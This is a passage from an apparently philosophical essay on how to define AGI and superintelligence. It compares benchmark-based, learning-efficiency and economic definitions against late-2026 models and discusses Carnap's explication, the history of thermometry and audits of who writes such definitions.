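His first theorem is that some system qualifies under one mix of tasks and fails under another. He proves this by taking a task the system does well and one it does badly, and considering a mix of only the first and a mix of only the second. This is the situation of A and B. The point is sound, but it doesn't follow that every system's status changes with the mix.

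Majumdar also claims that an arbitrarily small change in the mix of tasks can make a system stop meeting the definition, but his theorem doesn't establish this. Suppose the definition allows a system to fail at 5% of tasks, and the system fails at none in the original mix. If someone replaces 1% of the mix with tasks the system can't do, it fails at 1% and still meets the definition. The proof covers only changes larger than the permitted failure rate. A smaller change can disqualify only a system already close to the limit.

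His theorem about robustness has a similar fault. It implies that a system fails the requirement if rewording makes it do noticeably worse on any share of its tasks, however small. The last step of the proof works only if the requirement allows no exceptions, but his definition allows some. If the limit is 5% of tasks and rewording hurts a system on 1%, the system passes.

Another theorem shows that a system's lowest average across all possible mixes of a fixed list of tasks equals its score on its worst task. A system that scores at least 0.80 on its worst task therefore averages at least 0.80 on every mix, so a claim of AGI based on average performance can hold regardless of the mix. Majumdar concludes that no such claim can, and sets aside worst-case standards because adding one impossible task to the list would make every system fail. That is a good reason to choose the list carefully,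 but a worst-case standard is still well defined.

It is therefore only partly true that claims of AGI are undefined if they don't specify a mix. Majumdar defines AGI as a relation between a system and several other things, so under his definition "this system is AGI" is as incomplete as "Paris is between London". Whether the ordinary word works this way depends on how much its users have left open. Majumdar also allows a speaker to specify a limited class of mixes instead of a single mix, and the context often supplies a rough class. For example, nobody who predicts AGI has in mind a mix that is 90% knitting patterns. So "a pocket calculator is AGI" is false on every mix in the class, even though the claim doesn't specify a mix.

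### Do AI benchmarks share a common factor?

The choice of weights would matter much less if systems good at one thing were usually good at everything else. In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that schoolchildren who did well in one subject tended to do well in others. He proposed that a single general ability, which he called g, contributed to performance in all of them. Factor analysis, which grew out of his work, estimates how much of the variation in scores across many tests could be explained by a single number for each test-taker. In people, the largest factor usually explains 40% to 50% of the variation.

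For AI systems the figure can be much higher. David Ilić, in *Unveiling the General Intelligence Factor in Language Models* (2023), analyzed public scores for 1,232 models and found that one factor accounted for 85% of the variation. In 2024 Yangjun Ruan and colleagues studied about 100 models and got roughly 80%. But in 2023 Ryan Burnell and colleagues needed three factors to describe how 29 models performed on 27 tasks. They called the factors reasoning, comprehension and core language modeling.

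More recent evidence is also mixed. In 2025 Greg Burnham of Epoch AI found that benchmark scores mostly reflected one general component. He called a smaller component "Claudiness", because Anthropic's Claude models were relatively good at using tools to carry out long tasks and relatively weak at vision and mathematics. *On the Measure of a Model* (Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard, 2025) compared models' scores on ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, with their ratings on LMArena, where people vote for the answers they prefer. Models that did better on the puzzles didn't always get better ratings.

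Dhar and colleagues conclude that researchers should stop looking for intelligence and instead measure generality, which they define as average performance across an environment of tasks. Their definition weights each task by a probability, which someone still has to choose.

These results depend heavily on which models are in the sample. Among children aged 5 to 15, shoe size predicts reading ability, because older children have bigger feet and read better. Model size and the amount of training text can have the same effect as age. A sample that runs from tiny models to huge ones will show a large common factor even if the best models of any one year have quite different strengths. Many of the models on public leaderboards were also modified copies of a few originals, so 1,232 models provide less evidence than 1,232 independently developed ones would.

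A common factor can appear even when there is no general ability, as the psychologist Godfrey Thomson showed in 1916. Suppose a mind has thousands of unrelated small skills and each test draws on a random half of them. Any two tests then share about half their skills, so their scores correlate at about 0.5. With ten such tests, the common factor accounts for (1 + 9 × 0.5) / 10, or 55%, of the variation, which is more than researchers usually find in people.

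### When is a factor real?

*Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (1955), by the psychologists Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl, describes what further evidence is necessary. It deals with traits such as anxiety, which have no agreed measure to check a new test against. The tester first has to state a theory that connects the trait with other traits and with things people can observe. The test has construct validity to the extent that the theory's predictions about the scores come true. If a prediction fails, the test may not measure the trait, the theory may be wrong, or the experiment may have been flawed.

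A theory that one general ability lies behind AI benchmark scores makes several predictions:

- The factor should predict how models do on new kinds of tasks that their developers had never seen.
- Training that raises the factor should improve performance in domains that the training didn't cover.
- Among models of similar size that trained on similar amounts of text, those that are better in one domain should still tend to be better in others.

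High correlations between existing benchmarks don't test any of these. Developers often train models on material that resembles popular benchmarks, which can raise many scores without improving any general ability. In 2024, Ilić and the psychologist Gilles Gignac found a common factor in 591 models, and they ask in their paper's title whether it indicates general intelligence "or achievement". A factor that passed these tests would be a good candidate for the natural property that David Lewis's method of definition needs. Pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts unseen text, might then be a convenient way to track it.

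Even then, the factor might not put people and machines on the same scale. Suppose a language model and a law graduate get the same mark on the bar exam. Graduates who do well can usually interview a client and keep track of a case for months. The model may have earned its mark by reading far more than any graduate, and may be unable to do either. Chilson and Schwitzgebel make the same objection to giving machines IQ tests, which at best indicate wider abilities only in humans. To say that a machine had more of the factor than any human, researchers would first have to show that each test was related to the factor in the same way in people and machines. If the relationship differs, they can still compare the two one domain at a time, for example by having the model and the graduate interview the same client.

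## Do the leading definitions agree about today's systems?

Several groups have written definitions of AGI that could be applied to today's systems. Some compare a system's performance with people's, while others measure how efficiently it learns or how much paid work it can do. These definitions conflict on whether the leading models of late 2026 count as AGI, and sometimes applying one doesn't settle the question.

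### Levels of performance

Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?* describes six "Levels of AGI" that Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed in 2023: No AI, Emerging, Competent, Expert, Virtuoso and Superhuman. An emerging system is equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person. A competent system reaches at least the 50th percentile of adults who have the relevant skill, an expert system the 90th and a virtuoso the 99th, while a superhuman system outperforms everyone. A separate label records whether the system is narrow or general, so a chess program can be superhuman but narrow.

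Morris and colleagues called a general system at the top level "artificial superintelligence". Their standard is lower than I. J. Good's, because a system only slightly better than the best person at each task would meet it.

"Levels of AGI" rated the chatbots of 2023 as "emerging AGI", but it didn't specify which tasks to test, how many tasks make a system general or how to measure the human skill it has to match. These gaps matter more now that models are much better at some tasks than others. Given its results on TheoPhysEval, GPT-6 Astra would probably rate as "virtuoso" if the tasks were physics calculations, but it might not even rate as "competent" if they were jobs from a research office.

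### Ten abilities

In *A Definition of AGI* (2025), Hendrycks, Song and colleagues define AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and strong as those of a well-educated adult. To make this testable, they used the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed from about a century of factor analysis of human test scores. The theory puts general ability at the top, broad abilities below it and more than 80 narrow abilities at the bottom (*A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution*, 2026). One version lists 16 broad abilities. Hendrycks and colleagues dropped six physical or sensory ones, such as smell and touch, and based their definition on the rest.

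The ten abilities are general knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, reasoning about new problems, working memory, storing long-term memories, retrieving them, vision, hearing and speed. Each is worth 10%, and a system that scores 100% counts as AGI. Many of the tasks are easy for people, such as recalling a grocery list from an earlier conversation. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, but zero for storing long-term memories.

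Hendrycks and colleagues accept that other weights could be reasonable. If general knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics counted for 20% each, and the other seven abilities shared the remaining 40% equally, GPT-5's total would rise from 57% to 74%. But as long as every ability has some weight, a system reaches 100% only by getting full marks for all of them, so the choice of weights affects how close AGI seems but not whether a system has reached it.

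Other gaps do affect the verdict. A full score requires mastery of everything on the list, which many well-educated adults don't have, so the test is stricter than the definition's wording. Hendrycks and colleagues also expect people to do the grading themselves, and acknowledge that different graders might give different scores. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) adds that the definition doesn't specify whether performing well when prompted is enough. But the list of abilities comes from an existing theory, so nobody can pass a system by keeping only the abilities it is good at.

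The published scores are little help in judging today's models, because in August 2026 the website of Hendrycks and colleagues still gave results only for GPT-4 and GPT-5. If a current model fails the test, long-term memory is the most likely reason. *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*, a September assessment of Astra by the consultancy Forrester, found that the model learned during a session but kept none of that learning afterward. The test also can't identify superintelligence, because no system can score more than 100%. Hendrycks and colleagues define superintelligence separately, in the words of Bostrom's 2014 book.

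### Learning new skills

In 2019 the AI researcher François Chollet argued that benchmarks measure skill rather than intelligence. As *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) summarizes his argument, developers can produce skill with enough training data, so a high score need not reflect any general ability to reason. Chollet proposed measuring how efficiently a system acquires new skills. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs his tests, defines AGI in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* as the ability to "acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can".

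The foundation's newest test, ARC-AGI-3, consists of unfamiliar games with no instructions. A player has to find out by experiment what the controls do and what counts as winning. ARC Prize had about 500 members of the public play the games. The human baseline for each level is the median number of actions taken by the players who finished. GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the baseline on 96% of levels.

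The best models of last spring scored below 1% on ARC-AGI-3. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports the newest results, released on December 4. Scores depended on the harness, which is the software that connects a model to the game. ARC Prize's standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to write. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% with that harness and 100% with one that also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long conversations. Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 49.8% with the standard harness and 97.5% with one of the second kind. Claude Fable 5.2 had the best standard score, 81.2%.

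Both harnesses are defensible. OpenAI's *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* explains that ARC Prize chose a simple harness to expose models' weaknesses and compare them more fairly, whereas companies adapt a harness to each model's quirks. An adapted harness seems closer to what the human players experienced, since they could remember their reasoning between moves. But ARC Prize thinks a future AGI should be able to manage with the simple one. The claim "Astra plays these games as efficiently as people" has no definite truth value until someone specifies the harness.

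"Efficiently" needs specifying too. Astra is ahead if we count actions within a game, but people are far ahead if we count everything a player read before the game began, which is the measure Joscha Bach cares about. People almost certainly use less energy as well. ARC Prize estimates that a person's brain uses less than a tenth of a cent's worth of electricity per game, while the test run in which Astra scored 99.9% cost about $19,000.

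ARC Prize does not claim that Astra is AGI. Its games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of what people learn to do, and its definition covers *any* skill a human can acquire. One human skill that Astra couldn't learn as efficiently as people do would show that it falls short. Candidates are easy to think of, such as getting to know a colleague's preferences over several months, but nobody has published a comparison of Astra and people on such a skill.

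### Paid work

OpenAI's charter defines AGI in terms of economically valuable work. In *Do we already have AGI?*, Todd considers a stricter version, in which employers would rather hire an AI than a person for almost any job. Early in 2026, he thought AI had clearly not met this standard.

More recent evidence conflicts. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announced in September that the model handled the most demanding professional work with "unmatched speed, accuracy, and judgment", but didn't specify whether the comparison was with people or other models. In November Hong found that GPT-6.2 Astra met 65% of Epoch AI's expectations for an employee on Epoch's own tasks and Fable 5.2 met 82%, although the two models are about equal on Epoch's benchmark index. Epoch is only one office, so this can't settle what happens across most of the economy.

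In OpenAI's own test, GDPval, professionals from 44 occupations compare models' work with that of people. OpenAI reported no GDPval result for Astra (EconoTimes, 2026). GDPval covers only work done at a computer, so even a perfect result wouldn't show that Astra met the charter's standard unless "economically valuable work" excludes physical jobs.

### The *Nature* commentary

*Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* (Chen, Belkin and colleagues, *Nature*, February 2026) argues that AI already has general intelligence. It uses a common informal definition, the ability to do "almost all cognitive tasks that a human can do". In the main steps of the argument, quoted in Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, the paper says that any exact threshold would be arbitrary, but that people can recognize clear cases without one, since humans have general intelligence and pocket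 calculators don't. It also argues that we should judge machines as we judge other people, from what they say and do, without looking inside their heads.

Chen and colleagues sort the evidence into three tiers, as Erika Johnson of UC San Diego explains. The first is adequate conversation and basic literacy. The second is expert performance, such as gold medals in olympiads and PhD-level problem solving in several fields. The third is revolutionary scientific discovery, which few people ever achieve. Chen and colleagues said models had reached the first two tiers, which is more than we ask of a person. There is now a good case for the third in mathematics, where Levent Alpöge and Claude have proved the Riemann hypothesis, one of the field's most famous problems.

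Much of the commentary explains why other supposed requirements are unnecessary. A system that only answered questions, like the oracle at Delphi, could be intelligent without forming goals or having a body. It also wouldn't have to learn quickly, because a chess master who took ten years to reach that level plays as well as one who took one year.

Several philosophers objected in the comments on the Daily Nous report. Daniel Story pointed out that the commentary defines AGI by what humans can do, and then calls it an anthropocentric bias to require AGI to do the tasks humans do with their bodies. Elisa Freschi thought the chess comparison understates how differently humans and models learn, since a child needs only a tiny fraction of the language that a model reads. Will Conner found it plausible that general intelligence requires forming new goals in new situations, and complained that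 the commentary dismisses this idea without really arguing against it. Kenny Easwaran questioned the commentary's assumption that humans have general intelligence. Alan Turing showed that a single machine can carry out any computation that any other machine can, but Easwaran doubted that Turing would have applied this kind of universality to intelligence.

Tim Maudlin argued against inferring intelligence from behavior, since an enormous look-up table, much like Ned Block's imaginary machine, could produce all the right answers with no intelligence. He also pointed out that a quick look is usually enough to tell that an apple grew on a tree, but not if we know that people nearby have been making convincing fakes. In the same way, he thinks, knowing that engineers built a system to produce humanlike answers should change what we infer from those answers.

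Maudlin may well be right about the word "intelligence". His objection has less force against a definition that mentions only tasks, because a look-up table that could do almost all human tasks would satisfy that definition regardless of how the table worked. Chen and colleagues define general intelligence by tasks, but they also want to conclude that people are "no longer alone in the space of general intelligence", which suggests they mean something more than a list of accomplishments.

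The longest reply is *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, by Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus. They say that AGI originally meant robust, flexible ability in unfamiliar situations, and that the commentary weakens the term by relying on benchmarks, which developers can train for. They cite an experiment in which people and language models rated the reliability of news sources. Their ratings often matched, but when the evidence was thin or conflicting, people tended to withhold judgment while the models gave confident answers.

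Some of this reply is out of date. It describes AI's mathematical results as isolated solutions to sometimes obscure problems, which is no longer accurate, and models now do well at games they have never seen. But Epoch's tests provide newer support for the claim that benchmark scores exaggerate how well models do ordinary work.

### The verdicts

The table applies each standard to the leading models of late 2026, mainly GPT-6.2 Astra, Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4 Argon.

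| Standard | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Levels of AGI: emerging | Met | The chatbots of 2023 already qualified |
| Levels of AGI: competent | Not decidable on public evidence | No agreed list of tasks |
| Levels of AGI: superhuman | Not met | Any wide list would include work that people still do better |
| Ten abilities, full marks | Not decidable on public evidence | No published score since GPT-5, though weak long-term memory makes a pass unlikely |
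| ARC-AGI-3, harness that preserves reasoning | Met | GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% |
| ARC-AGI-3, standard harness | Not met | The best score is 81.2% |
| Learning any human skill as efficiently as people | Not decidable on public evidence | The games cover only a few kinds of skill |
| Outperforming humans at most economically valuable work | Not decidable on public evidence | Nobody has measured it, though Epoch's results count against it |
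| Preferred to a person for almost any job | Not met | Models fall short of Epoch's standard for employees |
| *Nature* commentary: conversation and expert tiers | Met | Olympiad medals and expert problem solving in several fields |
| *Nature* commentary: almost all human cognitive tasks | Not decidable on public evidence | "Almost all" and "cognitive" are open to interpretation |

The two ARC-AGI-3 verdicts differ because of a missing parameter. OpenAI and ARC Prize accept both of Astra's scores and disagree only about which harness to use. Missing parameters also explain why nobody can say whether today's models are "competent" or do "most" valuable work. Story's objection also comes from a missing parameter, because the commentary doesn't specify whether tasks that involve a body count as cognitive.

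Freschi and Chollet disagree with Chen and colleagues about what "intelligence" means. Everyone accepts that models learn from far more text than children do, but Chollet defines intelligence as efficiency in learning, whereas Chen and colleagues look at what a system can do once it has learned. Maudlin and Conner also disagree with Chen and colleagues about meaning, since a complete record of a model's answers wouldn't settle whether intelligence depends on how a system works or on whether it forms its own goals.

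How reliable models are in unfamiliar work is a question of fact. Quattrociocchi and colleagues think that models perform much worse outside the test setting, and more studies like Epoch's could show how often this happens.

People often treat these disputes as one. On September 6 Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, posted "AGI has arrived", and the psychologist Gary Marcus replied that he had offered no evidence and no definition. Forrester agreed with Marcus that Huang's claim was closer to marketing than measurement, but concluded that AGI had arrived. It judged that Astra only just met the definition Forrester had published 13 months earlier, which is based on whether software can teach itself skills, build tools and collaborate. It accused Marcus of changing his requirements to ones that describe superintelligence. Forrester and Marcus mostly agree about what Astra can do,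 so this too is largely a disagreement about what "AGI" means.

*Turing cycles* (2026), a philosophy blog's reply to the commentary, argues that human-level intelligence is a set of intertwined abilities, so AI has it in one sense and lacks it in another. This is right, but the table shows that people can often say which sense they mean and then get a definite answer.

### Approaching the Bay Area

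In June 2026 the AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving compared the situation to driving toward the San Francisco Bay Area. The destination is vague, but a driver far away knows which way to go. Disputes about exactly where it is grow as the driver gets closer.

Santa Cruz is an example of such a dispute. It lies outside the nine counties that make up the Bay Area for regional planning, but inside the larger area that the Census Bureau groups around San Francisco. Someone leaving Chicago for the Bay Area doesn't need to know whether Santa Cruz is part of it. Toner makes a similar point about AGI. Researchers adopted the term in the early 2000s to contrast general systems with narrow ones, and every system was then so far from general that the details of the definition hardly mattered.

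"AGI" is a vague term, so we should expect disagreement about it to grow as machines reach its borderline cases. That growing disagreement doesn't prove that the term never meant anything. If it were meaningless, people would have had no reason to agree about the clear cases either, but Chen and colleagues and their critics all agree that a pocket calculator doesn't have general intelligence.

The comparison works less well against other critics. Pinker wasn't relying on the recent disputes, because he called general intelligence meaningless in 2022, the year before Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig announced that AGI had arrived. He accepted that psychologists' *g* is a meaningful statistic, as horsepower is for a car. His objection was that neither one explains how anything works, and pointing out that a term has a vague boundary doesn't answer that.

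AI Snake Oil's *AGI is not a milestone* asks why it wouldn't be obvious when someone had built AGI, if AGI is such a momentous achievement. Irving's comparison to the Bay Area supports this criticism, since drivers can be well inside the area without having noticed when they entered it. Anyone who treats AGI's arrival as an event with a date has to say where the boundary is.

The comparison also assumes that there is only one destination. Suppose two drivers leave Chicago for "the coast", one bound for San Francisco and the other for Portland, Oregon. They can follow the same highway for more than a thousand miles, with no reason to notice that they mean different places until it divides in Utah. "AGI" has turned out to be partly like this, because today's models are much closer to matching people's range of abilities than to matching how efficiently people learn. The two drivers need to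 name their cities, because defining "the coast" more precisely wouldn't help them.

Toner defends the word "superintelligence" as a rough pointer, assuming that superintelligence is still far away. It may be closer in some domains, as *The term AGI is almost useless at this point*, a forum post about her essay, argues. The clearest example is mathematics, where AI has now proved theorems that defeated specialists for decades, so people who call a system superintelligent at mathematics need to say whether it must outdo every mathematician on most problems or on nearly all of them, and by how much.

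## What makes a redesigned definition better than the word it replaces?

Someone who says how many mathematicians a machine has to outdo, and by how much, to count as "superintelligent" is proposing a new meaning for the word rather than reporting the one it already has. No experiment can show that such a proposal is true, but some proposals are much better than others, and philosophers have several ways of telling which.

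### Carnap's four requirements

Rudolf Carnap used the term *explication* for deliberately replacing an inexact concept with a more exact one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methodology* explains that this work begins with examples that show which use of the old word matters, before anyone writes a definition. When Alfred Tarski defined "true", for instance, he meant the word as it applies to sentences, not to friends.

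In 1950 Carnap listed four requirements for the new concept. It should be similar enough to the old one to replace it, but more exact, and it should also be fruitful and simple. People can use a fruitful concept to state general laws or connect it to theories that already work. Each requirement is a matter of degree. Simplicity comes last and is used to choose between candidates that do equally well on the others.

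Carnap allowed the new concept to differ considerably from the old one. For example, people once called whales fish, but zoologists' concept of fish excludes them. The narrower concept is more fruitful because many more generalizations hold for the animals it covers, including that nearly all of them have gills.

A word with two meanings may need two replacements. Scientists say that evidence "confirms" a hypothesis both when the evidence makes the hypothesis probable and when it only makes it more probable. Suppose a disease affects one person in 1,000, and a positive test raises a patient's probability of having it to 5%. The result makes the disease 50 times more probable, but the patient still very likely doesn't have it, so the result confirms the disease only in the second sense.

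Carl Hempel showed that several plausible principles about confirmation together imply that every statement confirms every other. Carnap found that some of these principles are about high probability and others about increases in probability, so the absurd conclusion doesn't follow. He admitted confusing the two himself in parts of his book's first edition.

On Carnap's view, a word has no single correct explication, so two definitions of "superintelligent" could both be good for different purposes.

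### How thermometers improved

Carnap pointed out that scientific concepts often develop from a plain label ("warm") to a comparison ("warmer than") and then to a number ("25 degrees"). "Superintelligent" is still a plain label, while chess ratings are roughly at the stage of the Celsius scale, on which differences are meaningful but ratios such as "twice as hot" are not.

Getting from "warmer than" to a number seems circular at first. A thermometer shows the height of a liquid, and turning heights into temperatures requires knowing how much the liquid expands as it gets hotter, but measuring that expansion requires a thermometer. NYU's *Inventing Temperature*, lecture notes on a book of that name by the philosopher and historian Hasok Chang, describes how people solved this problem.

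People first judged temperature by touch. They came to trust a column of liquid because it rose when things felt hotter, and then used it to correct their sense of touch. A deep cellar feels cool in summer and warm in winter, but a thermometer shows that its temperature hardly changes. Chang calls this process *epistemic iteration*, in which people start from a standard they know to be imperfect and use it to build a better one.

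The next problem was that different liquids gave different readings. In 1772 Jean-André De Luc tested them by mixing hot and cold water. On his scale water froze at 0 and boiled at 80, so he calculated that equal amounts of freezing and boiling water should make a mixture at 40. A mercury thermometer in that mixture read 38.6, an alcohol thermometer 33.7 and a water thermometer 19.2. De Luc concluded that nature had given us mercury for making thermometers. But he had assumed that water needs the same amount of heat to warm by one degree at every temperature. John Dalton thought the mixtures were really hotter than De Luc had calculated, René-Just Haüy thought they were cooler, and neither could settle the matter without a thermometer he already trusted.

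Henri Victor Regnault found a way to test thermometers that didn't depend on any theory of heat. He reasoned that if a type of thermometer is any good, thermometers of that type should at least agree with each other. Mercury thermometers failed this test. When the air thermometer read 350°C, a mercury thermometer made of one kind of glass read 360.5 and one made of another kind read 354. Air thermometers filled to different densities stayed within 0.3 degrees of each other up to about 340°C. Regnault's apparatus used mercury thermometers to make a small correction, but this did little harm because any error they introduced was slight and he was checking only whether the final readings agreed.

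William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, then gave temperature a theoretical definition in terms of heat and work, without mentioning any particular substance. Physicists used ordinary gas thermometers to measure how far real gases depart from the ideal gas of the theory, and used the results to correct the thermometers.

Something similar has begun to happen with AI. For example, GPT-6 Astra's answers exposed mistakes in the answer key TheoPhysEval's graders were using. Regnault's test is useful here too, because it doesn't require a theory of intelligence. GPT-6.2 Astra's scores on ARC-AGI-3 with two different harnesses were about 30 points apart, a much larger disagreement than the one between Regnault's two kinds of glass. By his standard, a score on those games isn't yet a measurement of the model alone.

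But Regnault's test can't help us choose between two instruments that are each consistent yet disagree with each other. A thermometer filled with a different gas read almost 3 degrees lower than his air thermometer at about 320°C. Agreement between independent methods helps more. In the 18th century the potter Josiah Wedgwood measured the heat of kilns by how much pieces of clay shrank in them. According to Chang, his critics' methods were no better established than his, and their main strength was that they agreed with each other. If tests of learning, paid work and scientific research began to rank AI systems in the same order, we would have a similar reason to think they measured one thing. They may never agree, since there may be no single thing for them to measure. Repeated correction worked for temperature partly because there was a single quantity to find.

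### Starting from what the word is for

Carnap mostly had scientific purposes in mind. The American philosopher Sally Haslanger asks what purposes a concept ought to serve, including moral and political ones, and looks for the concept that would serve them best. In a 2000 paper, she proposed that to be a woman is, roughly, to have a subordinate social position because people take one's body to be female. She wanted a concept that would help identify and fight an injustice. Critics objected that a woman whom nobody subordinates wouldn't count as a woman. The definition does imply this, and Haslanger hoped for a time when nobody would meet it.

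Her method requires people to say what a definition is for. A safety inspector might want a definition of superintelligence that is too easy to meet, because a false alarm does less harm than a missed danger. A historian trying to date the arrival of superintelligence has no reason to prefer false alarms.

Philosophers now call this work conceptual engineering. *Conceptual Engineering and Conceptual Ethics* (Burgess, Cappelen and Plunkett, 2020) describes it as assessing concepts, proposing improvements and trying to get people to adopt them. Each of these activities has critics.

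### Changing the subject

The Oxford philosopher Peter Strawson objected in 1963 that giving people a new concept doesn't solve the problem they had with the old one, and only serves "to change the subject". Carnap replied that many philosophical problems exist only because ordinary language is unclear, so we should expect them to disappear when someone makes the language clearer, as Hempel's paradox about confirmation did.

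This is a good reply to puzzles that come from confusion, but it doesn't help with the fear that people could lose control of a machine far more capable than they are. That fear wouldn't go away if everyone spoke more carefully. A definition of superintelligence that mentioned only exam scores could be exact and still leave out what a frightened person wanted to know. President Trump's executive order, which applies the word "superintelligence" to ordinary AI, is an extreme case.

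Strawson's objection is therefore a reason to take similarity seriously, but it doesn't rule out redefining words. Before adopting a new definition, we can ask the people who raised the original question whether an answer in the new terms would satisfy them.

### Getting people to use it

Herman Cappelen supports conceptual engineering, but in *Fixing Language* (2018) he argued that a word's meaning depends on its history, on experts and on the habits of millions of speakers, in ways nobody controls or fully understands. A philosopher who announces a better meaning for "superintelligence" therefore probably won't change what the word means. Cappelen still thinks people should try, much as they try to reduce injustice without controlling its causes.

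People rarely need to change a whole language to use a new definition. A contract can define a word for its own purposes, and a journal can require its authors to use a term in one way. In 2006 the International Astronomical Union adopted a definition of "planet" that excluded Pluto. Many people still call Pluto a planet, but this doesn't make astronomers' papers any less clear. A local definition does cause trouble when the word reaches readers who don't know the definition. If a company uses "superintelligence" in a narrow technical sense and then puts it in a press release, most readers will take it in the ordinary sense. A new word avoids this confusion, but people have to learn it.

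### Interested authors

The people with the most influence over a definition often have something to gain from it. J. E. Aguilera Briones, a management researcher in Mexico, tries to deal with this in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, released in June 2026. His framework includes an audit that asks five questions about a definition:

- Who wrote it?
- Who gains or loses if a system meets it?
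- Who decides whether a system has met it?
- Can anyone outside check that decision or appeal against it?
- Who may revise the definition, and what do they have to disclose?

His audit of OpenAI's charter found that the company wrote the definition of AGI itself. The company could gain either way, since announcing AGI would help it raise money and denying it might keep regulators away. The charter names nobody to certify AGI, gives outsiders no right of appeal and leaves revisions to the company. ARC Prize does better because it is a nonprofit that runs public competitions, although its own staff still control the tasks. Hendrycks and colleagues took their ten abilities from an existing psychological theory, but they chose how to adapt the tests to machines and did the grading themselves.

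Aguilera Briones doubts that any definition has a disinterested author. He doesn't conclude that an author's interest makes a definition wrong, but asks for disclosure, outside certification and rules for revision. He is most concerned about countries that import their definitions. By one index, 19 Latin American countries produce 6.6% of the world's output but receive about 1.12% of global investment in AI. He thinks such countries can use a shared international definition as long as they can examine it, dispute it and refuse later revisions. He calls this ability *definitional sovereignty*, and adds that a government doesn't gain it by letting a favored domestic company write the definition.

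Aguilera Briones is an interested author too, since he would benefit professionally if governments adopted his ideas. He admits this, but answers that his framework never classifies a system as AGI or not, so he has no stake in any particular verdict, and that anyone can inspect his criteria and rescore the definitions. That seems a fair answer, though it also means that his own scores deserve the same scrutiny.

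### Scoring the definitions of AGI

In the rest of the framework, Aguilera Briones rates definitions as high, partial or low on five criteria. A definition should supply a test that independent people could repeat. It should require breadth, either by fixing a range of domains before anyone sees the results or by testing systems on things they haven't prepared for. It should say whether a system has to set its own goals or may simply respond to prompts, and either answer earns a high rating. It should say which humans, or what other standard, the system has to match. Finally, it should be stable, so that nobody can move the threshold after seeing the results and people can still interpret old scores. He doesn't add up the ratings, because a total would hide the disagreements he wants to expose.

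He applied the criteria to five families of definition and to the view that a single shared definition of AGI is neither available nor desirable. He then asked what each implies about a claim he wrote himself, that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks.

| Family | Test | Breadth | Autonomy | Comparison | Stability | Is the claim true? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
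| Better than people at most tasks | Partial | Low | Low | Low | Low | Yes, if we accept the tasks chosen |
| Economic (OpenAI's charter) | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial | Undecided |
| Levels of AGI | Partial | High | High | Partial | Partial | No, only "emerging" |
| Ten abilities | High | High | Partial | High | Partial | No |
| Learning new skills (ARC) | High | High | Partial | High | Partial | No |
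| No single shared definition | Low | – | – | – | – | No answer |

The claim and the definition based on ten abilities both compare systems with a well-educated adult. The definition requires a system to match that adult on all ten abilities, while the claim requires only success at many separate tasks. Aguilera Briones concludes that nobody can judge whether the claim is true or false until its supporters say which tasks they mean and who decides.

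Aguilera Briones chose the definitions, wrote the criteria and did the scoring himself, and he acknowledges that nobody has tested whether other people would give the same ratings. The low ratings in the first row are also less damaging than they look, because he assembled that definition from things various people had said. Rating a definition that someone has defended, such as the one in the *Nature* commentary, would be more informative.

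His evidence about AI systems dates from 2024 and 2025, including a best competition score of 24% on ARC-AGI-2. Models have since done far better on that benchmark's successor, so the last column of the table is out of date, but the ratings don't depend on how good the systems are.

His criterion of stability conflicts with the lesson of the thermometers. ARC's designers replaced their first test with a harder one, openly and for good reasons, but the change counts against them under this criterion because scores on the two tests aren't comparable. Regnault's preference for air over mercury had the same drawback. Improving a measure usually breaks some comparisons, and the best its designers can do is run the old and new versions side by side for a while so that others can convert results between them.

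Aguilera Briones also matches his criteria to Carnap's requirements. The match is weakest for fruitfulness, which he connects with stability and accountable revision. A definition could be well supervised and stay the same for 50 years without helping anyone discover a general truth about machines. He can reply that his purpose is to settle public disputes rather than do science, and he accepts that someone who wanted to forecast AI or guard against its risks would weigh the criteria differently.

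### Concepts that people will always dispute

Perhaps no definition of AGI will win general acceptance. The philosopher W. B. Gallie argued in 1956 that some concepts, such as art and democracy, are *essentially contested*. Calling a country a democracy is partly a way of praising it, whether for fair elections, equality, public participation or something else. People who rank these differently will keep disagreeing about which countries are truly democratic, even if they agree on all the facts.

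Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart (2024) take a similar view of AGI in *Unsocial Intelligence*. They call intelligence a *thick* concept, one that both describes and evaluates, as "healthy" does. One of their examples is Steve Wozniak's test, in which a machine has to enter an unfamiliar American home and make coffee. "Levels of AGI" leaves out physical tasks like this one without explaining why. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues argue that this choice reflects a judgment about which kinds of work matter, and that we should expect people with different values to choose differently.

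They are probably right about why the disagreement persists. But "superintelligence" fits Gallie's description less well than "democracy" does, since many people who use the word are warning about something rather than praising it. Gallie also thought rival users of a contested concept look back to a shared example, and no machine is such an example for superintelligence. Aguilera Briones leaves open whether AGI meets all of Gallie's conditions.

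Even if it does, narrower concepts can be precise. Political scientists who disagree about democracy can agree on which governments have lost an election and left office. Gallie gives a reason not to expect one definition to suit everybody, but people can still write one that suits a particular job.

### Redefine, split or drop

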